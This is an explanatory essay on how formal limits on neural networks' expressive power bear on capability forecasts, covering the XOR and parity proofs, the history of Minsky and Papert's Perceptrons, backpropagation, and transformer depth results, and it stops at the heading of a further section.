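# How formal limits on a method's expressive power should affect expectations about its future capabilities

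## What a limit on expressive power says and does not say

A model class is a set of models that share a structure and differ only in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights in a neural network. The expressive power of the class is the set of functions that its members can compute. A limit theorem proves that no member of the class, or none below a stated size, can compute a particular function. The best-known limit theorem concerns networks of the 1960s with a single layer of adjustable weights, and similar results now exist for transformers, the networks behind current language models.

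Forecasts about a method's future remain uncertain even when a proof shows that the method cannot compute something. They are usually about something other than what was proved, such as whether machines built along these lines will translate or do research in ten years. Getting from the proof to such a forecast takes several further steps, and people disagree about most of them.

### A limit theorem in four inequalities

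A threshold unit takes inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the offset b are its parameters. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. If some choice of parameters made the unit compute XOR, the four possible inputs would impose four conditions:

- (0,0) must give 0, so b ≤ 0
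- (1,0) must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- (0,1) must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- (1,1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b ≤ 0, the right-hand side is at least 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is positive. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of parameters works.

An online textbook chapter, *The XOR Problem*, also presents the argument geometrically. The four inputs are the corners of a square, and a threshold unit divides the plane along a straight line. XOR is 1 at the ends of one diagonal and 0 at the ends of the other. The diagonals cross, so no straight line can separate the two pairs. Of the 16 functions of two binary inputs, only XOR and its negation cannot be computed by a single threshold unit. In the chapter's experiment, a unit trained on XOR with the standard learning rule of the period gets all four inputs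 wrong in each of the last ten of 100 passes through the data. More passes would not have helped, because the inequalities rule out every setting of the weights, including settings that no training procedure would reach. A limit theorem is strong because it applies to all data and all training methods.

One more layer removes the obstacle. Let two hidden units, that is, units between input and output, compute

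h₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0 (at least one input is 1)
h₂ = 1 if −x₁ − x₂ + 1.5 > 0 (the inputs are not both 1)

and let the output unit compute y = 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 > 0, so that it fires only when both hidden units do.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The impossibility proof remains correct, but the new network violates one of its conditions. A network can also compute XOR by violating a different condition. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a set of lecture slides by Grosse and Ba, keeps the single unit and gives it the product x₁x₂ as a third input. With weights 1, 1 and −2 and an offset of −0.5, that unit computes XOR. According to the slides, this is not a general solution, because good extra inputs are hard to pick by hand.

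### Four questions that people run together

"Can the method do it?" may mean any of the following.

1. Expression: does some member of the model class compute the function?
2. Size: how large does that member have to be?
3. Training: will a feasible procedure, with feasible data, find it?
4. Need: does the task in the forecast require that function at all?

*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) defines a set of inputs L as expressible within a class of functions F if some single f in F correctly decides, for every input x, whether x belongs to L. L is inexpressible in F if every f in F errs on at least one x. For example, a unit that computes plain "or" agrees with XOR on three of the four inputs, but this still counts as a failure under the theorem. The paper also stresses that expressibility is relative to a restricted class, since the class of all functions contains a correct classifier even for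 problems that no computer program can solve. The claim that neural networks cannot express something therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the networks are restricted, such as by depth or size.

A network may be able to compute a function in principle but need too many units to be practical. *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024), a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, gives a recipe for computing any function of binary inputs with two layers. Each input pattern on which the function is 1 gets its own hidden unit, and the output fires if any hidden unit does. Parity, which is 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd, extends XOR to more inputs. Half of all input patterns satisfy it, so the recipe takes 2¹⁹ = 524,288 hidden units for twenty inputs and about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred. But the textbook chapter *Breaking Through* points out that one hidden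 layer is enough for parity of any number of bits, and this layer can be much smaller than the recipe's. If the k-th hidden unit fires when at least k inputs are 1, the output can add up the hidden units with alternating signs and compare the total with 0.5, which takes only twenty hidden units for twenty inputs. A proof that a function needs a large network therefore has to rule out every smaller network, including designs nobody has thought of yet.

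If the class cannot express a function, training cannot find it there. Training may also fail to find a function that the class can express. Researchers in 1969 knew that networks with a hidden layer could express XOR, but they did not know how to train them, according to *Theory of Neural Networks*, another set of notes from Notre Dame. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that certain networks exist but warns that gradient descent, the usual training method, may not reach them.

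Need gets the least attention of the four, perhaps because no theorem addresses it. A mail filter that adds up suspicious words doesn't need to compute whether their number is odd. Other tasks require a difficult function in a less obvious way. For example, to follow a chess game from the list of moves, a system must track the board accurately through every move. Even then, the task may not require computing the function exactly, and a function that the class can express may be good enough. To argue from a limit theorem to a failure in practice, one has to show that no function in the class is good enough for the task.

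### Hardest inputs, long inputs and unproved conjectures

A model expresses a function only if it gives the right answer on every input, so most limit theorems are worst-case claims about the hardest inputs. They apply to a model that errs on one input in a billion as well as to one that is usually wrong. How often the hardest inputs come up in practice is an empirical question.

Most are also asymptotic, meaning they concern inputs of unboundedly growing length. For many classes they have to be, because there are finitely many inputs at any fixed length, and a large enough network can store all the answers, as in the listing recipe above. The typical claim is therefore that any given model of the class, or any family of models that grows slowly enough, fails from some length onwards. The proof often doesn't specify that length, which might be twelve or twelve million. Growth rates are also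 a poor guide to small cases. For example, 2ⁿ eventually far exceeds 1000n², but it is smaller up to n = 18.

Some proofs also depend on an unproved conjecture. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry problems require, sorts problems into classes. Most specialists believe that many pairs of these classes differ, as in the famous case of P and NP, but nobody has proved it. A conditional limit theorem shows that if the model could compute the function, two such classes would be the same. Several of the limits on transformers are conditional in this way and involve TC0, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. The XOR proof depends on no conjecture. Reliance on a conjecture is probably a forecaster's smallest concern. It is reasonable to give a well-established conjecture a high probability and to direct more doubt at whether the premises describe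 the system at hand.

### Theorems that promise everything

Twenty years after the best-known limits on single-layer networks, two papers proved results of the opposite kind, known as universal approximation theorems. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer, whose output is a sum

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N).

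Each term is one hidden unit, and σ is a sigmoidal function, meaning that σ(x) tends to 0 as x goes to −∞ and to 1 as x goes to +∞. If σ is continuous, then for every continuous function f on the n-dimensional unit cube and every error ε > 0, some such sum stays within ε of f at every point of the cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, allowed activation functions with jumps and extended the result to practically any function that an application could involve. For this larger set of functions they used a weaker notion of closeness, which allows the network to be far off on some inputs as long as those inputs are improbable.

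The theorem does not conflict with the XOR proof, which concerns networks with no hidden layer. It fixes the function and the error first, and N may then be as large as necessary, with weights of any size. Cybenko wrote that he had dealt only with existence and that he suspected most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". His proof does not provide the weights either, because it assumes that the sums cannot approximate some continuous function and derives a contradiction.

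The number of pieces needed to approximate a function on a grid can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For a function of one variable between 0 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, a construction in *Feedforward Neural Networks* achieves an error of 0.1 with straight pieces 0.05 wide, so twenty pieces are enough. A grid with the same spacing in ten dimensions has 20¹⁰ cells, about ten trillion, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Some functions are much easier to approximate. In *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Barron (1993) proved that if a function meets a condition on its Fourier transform, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n with n hidden units. But a forecaster rarely knows whether the function behind a practical task meets that condition with a constant small enough for the bound to be useful. A small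 number of units also does not always mean that a network is simple. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) cites constructions in which irregular activation functions let a network of fixed size approximate essentially any function.

Hornik and colleagues inferred that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units or a target that the input does not determine. That inference is sound, and in effect it admits that size and training remain open questions. They also concluded that the successes of such networks up to then were "not just flukes", but the theorem supports this conclusion less strongly than they suggested. Fourier series are universal in the same sense, as Cybenko remarked, and nobody expects them to be able to converse. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, count roughly 33 years from the theorem to ChatGPT,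 which they call the definitive proof of the potential the theorem had established. But the theorem was true throughout those years, however well or badly networks performed, so nobody could have used it to predict when they would start to work or on which tasks.

Proving that a method can express a function shows only that it meets a necessary condition for success, while proving that it cannot is final for the exact class of methods the proof covers. In practice, though, a limit theorem rules out about as little as universal approximation guarantees, because it is often easy to move outside that class. For example, adding two hidden units to a perceptron is enough for it to compute XOR.

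### Model class and research programme

A theorem about the limits of expressive power applies to a model class, such as one threshold unit applied to two raw inputs. Most forecasts are about a research programme, such as neural networks, which keeps its name and central idea as engineers move from one model class to another. A good deal of misunderstanding comes from confusing the two. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a textbook chapter on the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, describes how the theorem that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute XOR became the belief that neural networks cannot. A result may not carry over even between similar designs. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of proofs about the benefits of depth in sum-product networks, which need not hold for other architectures.

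The distinction can also make optimism too easy. If a programme counts as the same one no matter what changes, no theorem can count against it, and a forecast that it will succeed means little. Changing the class can also sacrifice useful properties. The learning rule for a single threshold unit is guaranteed to find suitable weights whenever they exist, but that guarantee was lost when a hidden layer was added to solve XOR. A forecaster therefore has to say which changes still count as the same approach, and then estimate how likely it is that someone will find a change that removes the limit without sacrificing too much.

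People disagree about how much a limit theorem should lower confidence in an approach, and they hold three main views. Some think it should lower confidence substantially, because a method that fails on something simple probably also lacks something that harder tasks need. Others think it should hardly lower confidence at all, because engineers change their model classes and real tasks seldom require the excluded function in its exact, worst-case form. A third group thinks it should lower confidence only in versions that keep the proof's premises, and that the theorem is mainly useful for showing which premise to drop. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) similarly uses expressive power as a guide to designing language models that go beyond the pure transformer.

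## The perceptron proofs and what was concluded from them

People on all sides of this disagreement cite *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), which proved that the best-known learning machines of the 1960s could not recognise certain simple patterns. The proofs covered less than many readers supposed. The dates also do not fit well with the popular view that the proofs are why neural networks remained a small field until the mid-1980s.

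### Rosenblatt's machine and its guarantee

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron in the late 1950s. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, is the fullest account of what followed. The machine Rosenblatt's group built, the Mark 1, had 400 light sensors in a 20 × 20 grid, 512 "association units" and eight output units. The wiring from the sensors to the association units was mostly random and never changed. An association unit fired when enough of its inputs were active, making it a crude detector for some combination of points on the grid. Only the connections from these detectors to the outputs could learn. Electric motors adjusted the weights of these connections by turning variable resistors.

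To train it, someone showed the machine a picture and compared its output o with the correct answer t, each of them 0 or 1. Every weight then changed by

Δw = η(t − o)v,

where v is 1 if the detector fired and 0 if it did not, and η is a small fixed step. If the output was 0 and should have been 1, every active detector gained weight. If it was 1 and should have been 0, every active detector lost weight. A correct answer changed nothing.

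In 1960 Rosenblatt published the perceptron convergence theorem, a guarantee for this procedure. If some setting of the weights sorts all the training pictures correctly, the procedure reaches such a setting from any starting weights after finitely many corrections, as long as training keeps returning to every picture. Minsky later told a journalist that he had not believed the claim at first and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

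A standard modern proof also bounds the number of corrections. Treat the threshold as one more weight, start with all weights at zero and take η = 1. Suppose that a weight vector w* of length 1 sorts every picture correctly with a margin of at least γ, and that no input vector is longer than D. Each correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of w*, so after n corrections their length is at least nγ. Corrections happen only on pictures that the current weights get wrong, so each one increases the squared length by at most D², and after n corrections the squared length is at most nD². Together these give n²γ² ≤ nD², or n ≤ (D/γ)², a bound that can be enormous if the margin is tiny.

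The theorem is about training, and it assumes that a correct setting of the weights exists. It does not establish which tasks have one.

### The claims of 1958 and the problems of 1962

The public heard about the perceptron before the Mark 1 existed. In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which paid for the project, held a press conference in Washington at which Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulation on an IBM 704. The simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square lay on the left or right of its field, and it answered correctly in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In a second article, the paper reported that Rosenblatt predicted later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names and, after one more step that he admitted was difficult, translate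 speech instantly from one language into another.

Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and Olazaran points out that a government agency had to publicise the research it paid for. But Rosenblatt made some of the grand claims himself, writing in 1959 of a machine "capable of having original ideas".

The demonstration was also much narrower than it looked. A perceptron of this kind sorted pictures by how much they overlapped with pictures it had already seen, and squares on the left overlap with other squares on the left. It could not have distinguished triangles from squares of similar size if they had appeared in random positions.

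Rosenblatt knew that simple perceptrons had such limits. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he wrote that they had no capacity for what he called pure generalisation, such as carrying over a response from a square on the left to a square on the right that activates none of the same sensors. He also complained that they needed a large number of detectors, learned slowly and depended on a trainer. He listed fifteen open problems for perceptrons, including more complex perceptrons, and expected "mopping-up" work to solve the first twelve. He called two of the others "the most baffling impediments" to progress towards abstract thinking. One was separating a figure from its background, which includes telling whether a figure is all in one piece. The other was recognising relations, such as one object lying inside another, and forming abstract concepts.

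The list also contained a more technical item, an efficient way to train connections before the last layer. J. K. Hawkins had described the same gap in a 1961 review. He used XOR to show what a single layer could not do, and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function but that nobody had found general criteria for teaching the intermediate layers. Specialists thus had a simple example of the limit, and knew of a structure that would remove it, eight years before *Perceptrons* appeared.

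### Minsky and Papert's model

What they lacked on the negative side was a theory of how far the limit reached. Minsky and Papert supplied one. They treated a picture X as the set of black points on a grid. Each detector φ gives 1 or 0 for any picture, and the perceptron answers "yes" when

α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ.

The detectors are fixed in advance, while the weights α and the threshold θ may take any values.

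Without some restriction on the detectors, there would be no limits to prove, since one detector could compute the whole answer and the output could copy it. The main restriction was on how many points of the picture each detector may depend on. The number of detectors was unlimited. A perceptron's order is the largest number of points that any of its detectors depends on. The order of a task is the smallest order of any perceptron that performs it.

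Some tasks that sound difficult have a low order. A figure is convex if, for any two of its points, everything on the straight line between them also belongs to the figure. Any violation includes two black points with a white one between them, so it is enough to examine points three at a time. A perceptron can have one detector check each triplet for this pattern and answer "yes" if none fires. Three points per detector are enough on a grid of any size.

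### Parity

For parity, by contrast, at least one detector must depend on every point on the grid. We can see why with just three points, a, b and c, by comparing how a detector that depends only on a and b responds to the four pictures with an odd number of black points and the four with an even number.

| Odd picture (a b c) | Input to the detector (a b) | Even picture (a b c) | Input to the detector (a b) |
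|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 |

In each row the two pictures differ only at c, which the detector does not cover, so it fires on as many odd pictures as even ones. The same pairing works for any detector that leaves out at least one point. If every detector leaves one out, the weighted sum therefore has the same total over the four odd pictures as over the four even ones. But to compute parity, the weighted sum must exceed θ on every odd picture and on no even picture, which would make the odd total larger. So no perceptron whose detectors each leave out at least one point can compute parity.

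The argument does not depend on the number three. (Minsky and Papert's own proof instead used the number of times a polynomial can change sign.) With two points and detectors that cover one point each, the argument gives the familiar result about XOR. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* stresses that no number of additional detectors helps, however cleverly designed. Each detector in the Mark 1 could take at most 40 inputs from the 400 sensors, so no amount of training could have enabled that machine to compute parity over the whole grid.

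The theorem permits a perceptron with a detector that covers all the points, but that detector then has to do the global part of the computation, which defeats the purpose of adding up small pieces of local evidence. Minsky and Papert also found tasks for which suitable weights exist, but the ratio between the largest and the smallest weight grows faster than exponentially with the number of points. They wrote that no simple analogue device could store the whole range of weights for more than about twenty points.

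Minsky and Papert also objected to how people cited the convergence theorem. A physical machine has only finitely many weight settings, so it could also find a correct one by trying them all. The theorem's guarantee of eventual success is therefore worth little unless the learning rule is much faster than exhaustive search. They showed that for some geometric tasks, the rule's running time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the grid.

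### Connectedness

Minsky and Papert first proved that perceptrons cannot test whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, if the points each detector depends on all lie within a fixed distance of one another. Their proof uses four figures. One way to draw them is with three parallel bars, much longer than that distance. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one.

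| Figure | Left end joins middle to | Right end joins middle to | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₀₀ | top | top | no, the bottom bar is separate |
| X₁₀ | bottom | top | yes |
| X₀₁ | top | bottom | yes |
| X₁₁ | bottom | bottom | no, the top bar is separate |

No detector covers both ends. The weighted sum for any of these figures therefore splits into a part L from detectors near the left end, a part R from detectors near the right end, and a part M from all the others. L takes one of two values, L₀ or L₁, depending on the stroke at the left, and R likewise takes R₀ or R₁. M is the same for all four figures. A correct perceptron would have to satisfy

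L₁ + R₀ + M > θ and L₀ + R₁ + M > θ for the connected figures, and
L₀ + R₀ + M ≤ θ and L₁ + R₁ + M ≤ θ for the others.

Adding the first two conditions gives L₀ + L₁ + R₀ + R₁ + 2M > 2θ. Adding the last two shows that the same sum is at most 2θ. This is the same contradiction as in the XOR proof, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

Detectors that draw their points from anywhere on the grid are harder to rule out, and the proof took the authors many months. They showed that the order of connectedness increases without limit as the grid grows. On a 100 × 100 grid whose opposite edges join up, some detectors would have to cover many hundreds of points.

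An ordinary computer program can check whether a figure is all in one piece. It starts at one black point, marks the black points next to it, then their neighbours, and so on until it finds no more. If any black point is still unmarked, the figure is in several pieces. Minsky and Papert wrote that they were surprised by how little memory a step-by-step program needs for the task. The comparison made the limit look like a weakness of perceptrons rather than a sign that the task was hard.

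H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot do these things either. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two patterns, and it is almost impossible to tell by eye which one is connected. Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception, so the failures hardly mattered for his purpose. The reply works well for parity but less well for connectedness, since most people could sort the four figures in the table at a glance.

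### The judgement about more layers

None of these theorems limits networks in which several layers can learn and units may take as many inputs as they need. Minsky and Papert give their opinion of such networks in section 13.2, in a passage that Olazaran reprints. They praise the perceptron for its linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity, but see no reason to suppose that these virtues "carry over to the many-layered version". They call it an important research problem to elucidate "(or reject)" their intuitive judgement "that the extension is sterile". They then allow that someone may yet discover a powerful convergence theorem for layered machines.

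The authors labelled the judgement as intuitive and invited others to refute it. But it appeared near the end of a book of difficult proofs by two eminent researchers, and a reader who had not followed the mathematics could easily give the opinion as much weight as the theorems. Olazaran considered the passage carefully hedged rhetoric, meant to protect the authors if a training method turned up. That may be unfair, since they had no training method to report and said so.

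After interest in neural networks had revived, Papert (1988) recalled in *One AI or Many?* that people had read *Perceptrons* as proof that the whole approach was dead, although the book demonstrated "something much less than this". He admitted that the book was misleading where it suggested that single-layer machines were the heart of the field, but he denied that he and Minsky had meant to close the subject. By his count, more than half of the book reports surprising things that perceptrons can do.

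### Why the laboratories had already left

By the time the book appeared, two of the three main American projects had ended. One was at Stanford University, where Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had developed a learning rule in the same year as Rosenblatt. Their rule compares the target with the weighted sum s rather than with the final 0 or 1, so that Δw = η(t − s)v and larger errors produce larger corrections. They combined several such units into a machine called Madaline, whose units voted on the answer.

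When the vote was wrong, the trainer looked at the units that had voted for the wrong answer and corrected the one whose sum was closest to giving the right answer. The trainer could work out which units had to change because the voting stage was fixed. Once the second layer could also learn, that reasoning no longer worked, since the error might come from any hidden unit or from the weights that combined them. Threshold units made the problem harder, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged and so doesn't show whether the change was in the right direction.

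Widrow's group found a procedure for training two layers that seemed to work in small experiments, but they couldn't rely on it as they did on their single-layer rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 the single-layer rule began to do well in other applications, first in antennas that tuned out interference and later in equipment that removed echoes from telephone lines. Widrow pursued these applications and stopped working on neural networks.

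The other project was at Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organisation in nearby Menlo Park. From 1960 a group under Charles Rosen built a series of machines called Minos with support from the US Army. Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, wrote in 1965 that no efficient procedure was known for adjusting both layers of such a machine. Rosen remembered this as their most critical problem and said everybody was aware of it. The group was also running out of money. In 1965 or 1966 they turned to symbolic AI, which programs a computer to manipulate explicit descriptions of the world. They hired a former student of Minsky's to teach them the programming language LISP and began work on a mobile robot named Shakey.

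Rosenblatt, by then at Cornell University, continued his work with little money. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, said that his office could offer grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could fund projects at hundreds of thousands or even millions. According to Denicoff, Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out, partly because he promised no practical application. American science budgets had also been growing more slowly since about 1965. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

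### Did the book cause the decline?

The popular version still appears in short histories. Lehigh University's library exhibition page, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, credits the book with a "huge impact" and with making neural networks temporarily unpopular. Olazaran instead describes the book as the final push in a crisis that was well under way by the mid-1960s.

The people he interviewed disagreed about how much the critics mattered. Widrow thought that Minsky and Papert had defined a perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it useless, and that their results were largely irrelevant to the more complicated networks his own group had studied. By his account, the book had almost nothing to do with his decision to stop, and the dates support this. Rosen remembered more pressure, and said that Minsky had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Minsky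 recalled that by 1965 work on the machines was making no progress while their builders asked for money to make bigger ones, and that he and Papert then tried to work out what such machines could do. He cited SRI as a group that had already given up. Papert acknowledged "some hostility" behind the research and a wish to stop money and effort from going into misleading practical applications.

The decline began before the book was printed, so the book did not start it. Its arguments may still have contributed, because Minsky had put them forward in print in 1961 and in public debates with Rosenblatt from the late 1950s. Olazaran thinks Minsky probably also influenced the change of direction at SRI, which he visited as a consultant. But the perceptron researchers had themselves published the most important objections by 1962, so it is hard to know how much Minsky's criticism added.

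Olazaran's account also calls for some caution, because he works in a tradition of sociology which holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute. His conclusion that the critics won by gathering stronger allies is therefore partly an assumption he started with. He also carried out interviews in 1989, when neural networks were fashionable again and both camps had a reputation to protect. Neither problem affects the dates on which projects ended. In a later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran examines the belief that the debate had shown neural networks to be a dead end. He attributes that belief to the rise of symbolic AI as an established field with its own funding and authority, and adds that people rewrote the history once neural networks had revived.

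Researchers seem to have left the laboratories mostly because they could not train hidden layers and their budgets were shrinking. The book then probably made it harder to go back. It gave funders and newcomers a respectable reason to look elsewhere, and few people who could have answered it were still in the field. No one knows how much sooner the work would have resumed without it.

### Backpropagation

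The missing training method reached a wide audience in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented backpropagation in the two-volume collection *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Olazaran notes that they developed it as a generalisation of Widrow and Hoff's rule. The main change to the units was to replace the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve σ, so that every small change in a weight slightly changes the output. For an output unit k with weighted sum s_k, the error signal is

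δ_k = (t_k − o_k)σ′(s_k),

where σ′ is the slope of the curve. For a hidden unit j it is

δ_j = σ′(s_j) × (the sum of w_kj δ_k over all output units k),

where w_kj is the weight from j to k. A hidden unit thus receives a share of the blame in proportion to its influence on the units that went wrong. Each weight into unit j then changes by ηδ_j v, much as it did in 1960. With more hidden layers, the same calculation continues backwards through the network one layer at a time.

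One demonstration in the collection was a small network that learned XOR. It needed 2,232 presentations of an input, which Papert thought was poor for such a simple task. But the network had found weights for its hidden units without anyone choosing them by hand, which the groups at Stanford and SRI had failed to achieve.

The theorems of 1969 still held. Parity required some unit below the output to cover every point. The new networks could compute it because their hidden units were not restricted to small sets of inputs, and they could learn it because those units were trained too. Adding layers without lifting the restriction on inputs would not have been enough. If a network has two hidden layers and each hidden unit takes only ten inputs, no hidden unit depends on more than 100 points, so the parity theorem still applies to a grid of 400 points.

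Minsky and Papert were right to expect that multilayer networks would lose one of the perceptron's virtues. Backpropagation has no counterpart to Rosenblatt's convergence theorem, and it can settle on weights that do not solve the task even when better ones exist. Networks trained with it turned out to be useful anyway. According to Papert, the influential demonstrations of the 1980s did not depend on better hardware, since they all ran on small computers and could easily have been done in 1970.

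## The case that limits should lower confidence

Minsky and Papert did not accept that backpropagation had answered their criticisms. In 1988 they reissued *Perceptrons* with a new prologue and epilogue. Liu writes in *reading perceptron book* that they felt people had failed to learn the lesson of *Perceptrons* and that history was repeating itself.

In its strongest form, Minsky and Papert's argument uses a limit theorem as evidence about a whole way of computing. They suspected that most, and perhaps all, more complicated decision-making machines work partly as a perceptron does, by adding up small pieces of evidence. If they do, a task that a perceptron can't do because the answer depends on the whole picture will probably be hard for its successors too, even where the proof no longer applies. People who expect a larger version to succeed should then be able to explain how it would overcome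 the difficulty and what that would require.

### The epilogue of 1988

The epilogue acknowledges that the proofs do not carry over unchanged to networks in which several layers can learn. The 1969 text already named one machine, the Gamba perceptron, whose detectors are themselves threshold units and can each depend on every input point, so the theorems about order do not limit it.

Minsky and Papert nevertheless argued that the phenomena behind the theorems often persist in larger networks. This argument by analogy has a mixed record, and parity is evidence against it. Suppose that each detector fires when a particular set of points is entirely black, and that the weighted sum must be at least 1 on odd pictures and at most 0 on even ones. As Liu explains, the book proves that the detector covering all n points then needs a weight of size at least 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 512 for ten points and about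 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred. These enormous weights result from the kind of detector used. If the detectors instead count black points, as in the network described earlier, n of them are enough and the output weights are all 1 or −1.

Connectedness supports the analogy better. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can decide, for graphs of every size, whether a path joins two points (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*). Perceptrons have difficulty with much the same problem, although they have little in common with transformers.

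Minsky and Papert also warned in the epilogue that success on toy problems does not show what happens at scale, and Papert made the same point in his essay of that year. This is a sound rule of inference. With the detectors just described, a parity machine for ten points is easy to build and one for a hundred is infeasible. Minsky and Papert had also seen the pattern in practice. By their account, perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, and the machines usually did well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones and gained little from extra size or running time. But the rule cannot be used to predict which methods will deteriorate. Networks trained by backpropagation later improved as people enlarged them, so the warning misled those who read it as a forecast.

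The boldest claim in the epilogue was the conjecture that gradient descent would get stuck in large networks, except on problems of low order. As a general forecast the conjecture was wrong, since people train today's large language models by gradient descent. One could defend it by supposing that most useful tasks have a low order, or nearly so, but then it gives little reason for pessimism.

Merrill and Sabharwal also provide direct evidence from a high-order task. They trained transformers to track the combined effect of a sequence of permutations of five objects. Parity is a special case: if every permutation either changes nothing or makes one particular pair of swaps, the result depends only on whether that pair is applied an odd number of times. A perceptron would therefore need a detector that covers the entire sequence. The length of sequence that the trained networks could track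 with 95% accuracy grew with depth, and the fitted line gives about 310 permutations for 24 layers. The training data included the correct running result after every permutation, which probably made the task much easier than learning from final answers alone.

In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) called purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well". He thought that weakly structured networks could not handle parsing, recursion or searches through branching possibilities, essentially because they lacked the architecture for an adequate short-term memory. He was just as critical of symbolic systems, which he found too rigid for common sense, and wanted machines that combined the two. He did not derive these claims from a theorem. His list of tasks has held up poorly, since networks now parse sentences well.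 His explanation looks better, because a transformer has access to everything in its input, which gives it a kind of short-term memory that the networks he criticised lacked.

### How many layers connectedness needs

A commenter on the web forum LessWrong, using the name Marvin Minsky but with no confirmation that it was him, extrapolated from the book to a claim precise enough to check. The commenter wrote that even a multilayer network could not tell whether a picture shows one object or several unless it had about as many layers as the retina has points. The commenter admitted to having no decent proof, but thought the book's methods made the conclusion clear, because a network without loops cannot do the necessary recursion.

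The claim is false. It would be true if a network had to imitate the program that starts at one black point and spreads to its neighbours one step at a time, since a long winding figure can require a number of steps proportional to the number of points. But a network can double the distance at every stage instead. Let B₀(i, j) be true if i and j are the same point or neighbouring black points. Each stage then computes, for all points i, k and j,

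C(i, k, j) = B(i, k) and B(k, j)
new B(i, j) = C(i, k, j) for at least one k.

After ℓ stages, B(i, j) is true exactly when a path of at most 2^ℓ steps joins i to j. For n points, log₂ n stages (rounded up) are enough to cover every possible path. The figure is connected if B is then true for every pair of black points. A threshold unit can compute "and" or "or" over any number of inputs, so each stage takes two layers.

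| Grid | Points | Stages | Layers, with a few for the start and the final check | Layers according to the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 9 | about 21 | about 400 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 14 | about 31 | about 10,000 |

Finding out whether a path exists belongs to NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length if it may guess its steps. The machine guesses the path one point at a time and stores only its current position. Complexity theorists have long known that every problem in NL also belongs to AC1, the class of problems that circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates can solve with polynomial size and logarithmic depth.

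Merrill and Sabharwal prove a corresponding result for transformers. For a graph of n points, their construction repeats a block of two layers log₂ n times, rounded up, and adds 18 other layers. 32 layers are therefore enough for 128 points, which covers an 11 × 11 grid. However, the construction is wide, because it gives the transformer n³ blank tokens as working space, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. The threshold network for the 20 × 20 grid likewise needs 64 million "and" units at every stage. The commenter had also said that gaining new abilities from extra layers requires exponential resources. That is wrong for this task, because n³ log n is a polynomial, but the requirement is still large.

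The commenter was probably right that a fixed number of layers is not enough for pictures of every size, but wrong to assume that the task requires as much computation as one familiar procedure does. A forecaster should give an informal extension of a limit theorem much less weight than the theorem itself, even if it comes from someone who knows the proofs well.

### Search with one vector per document

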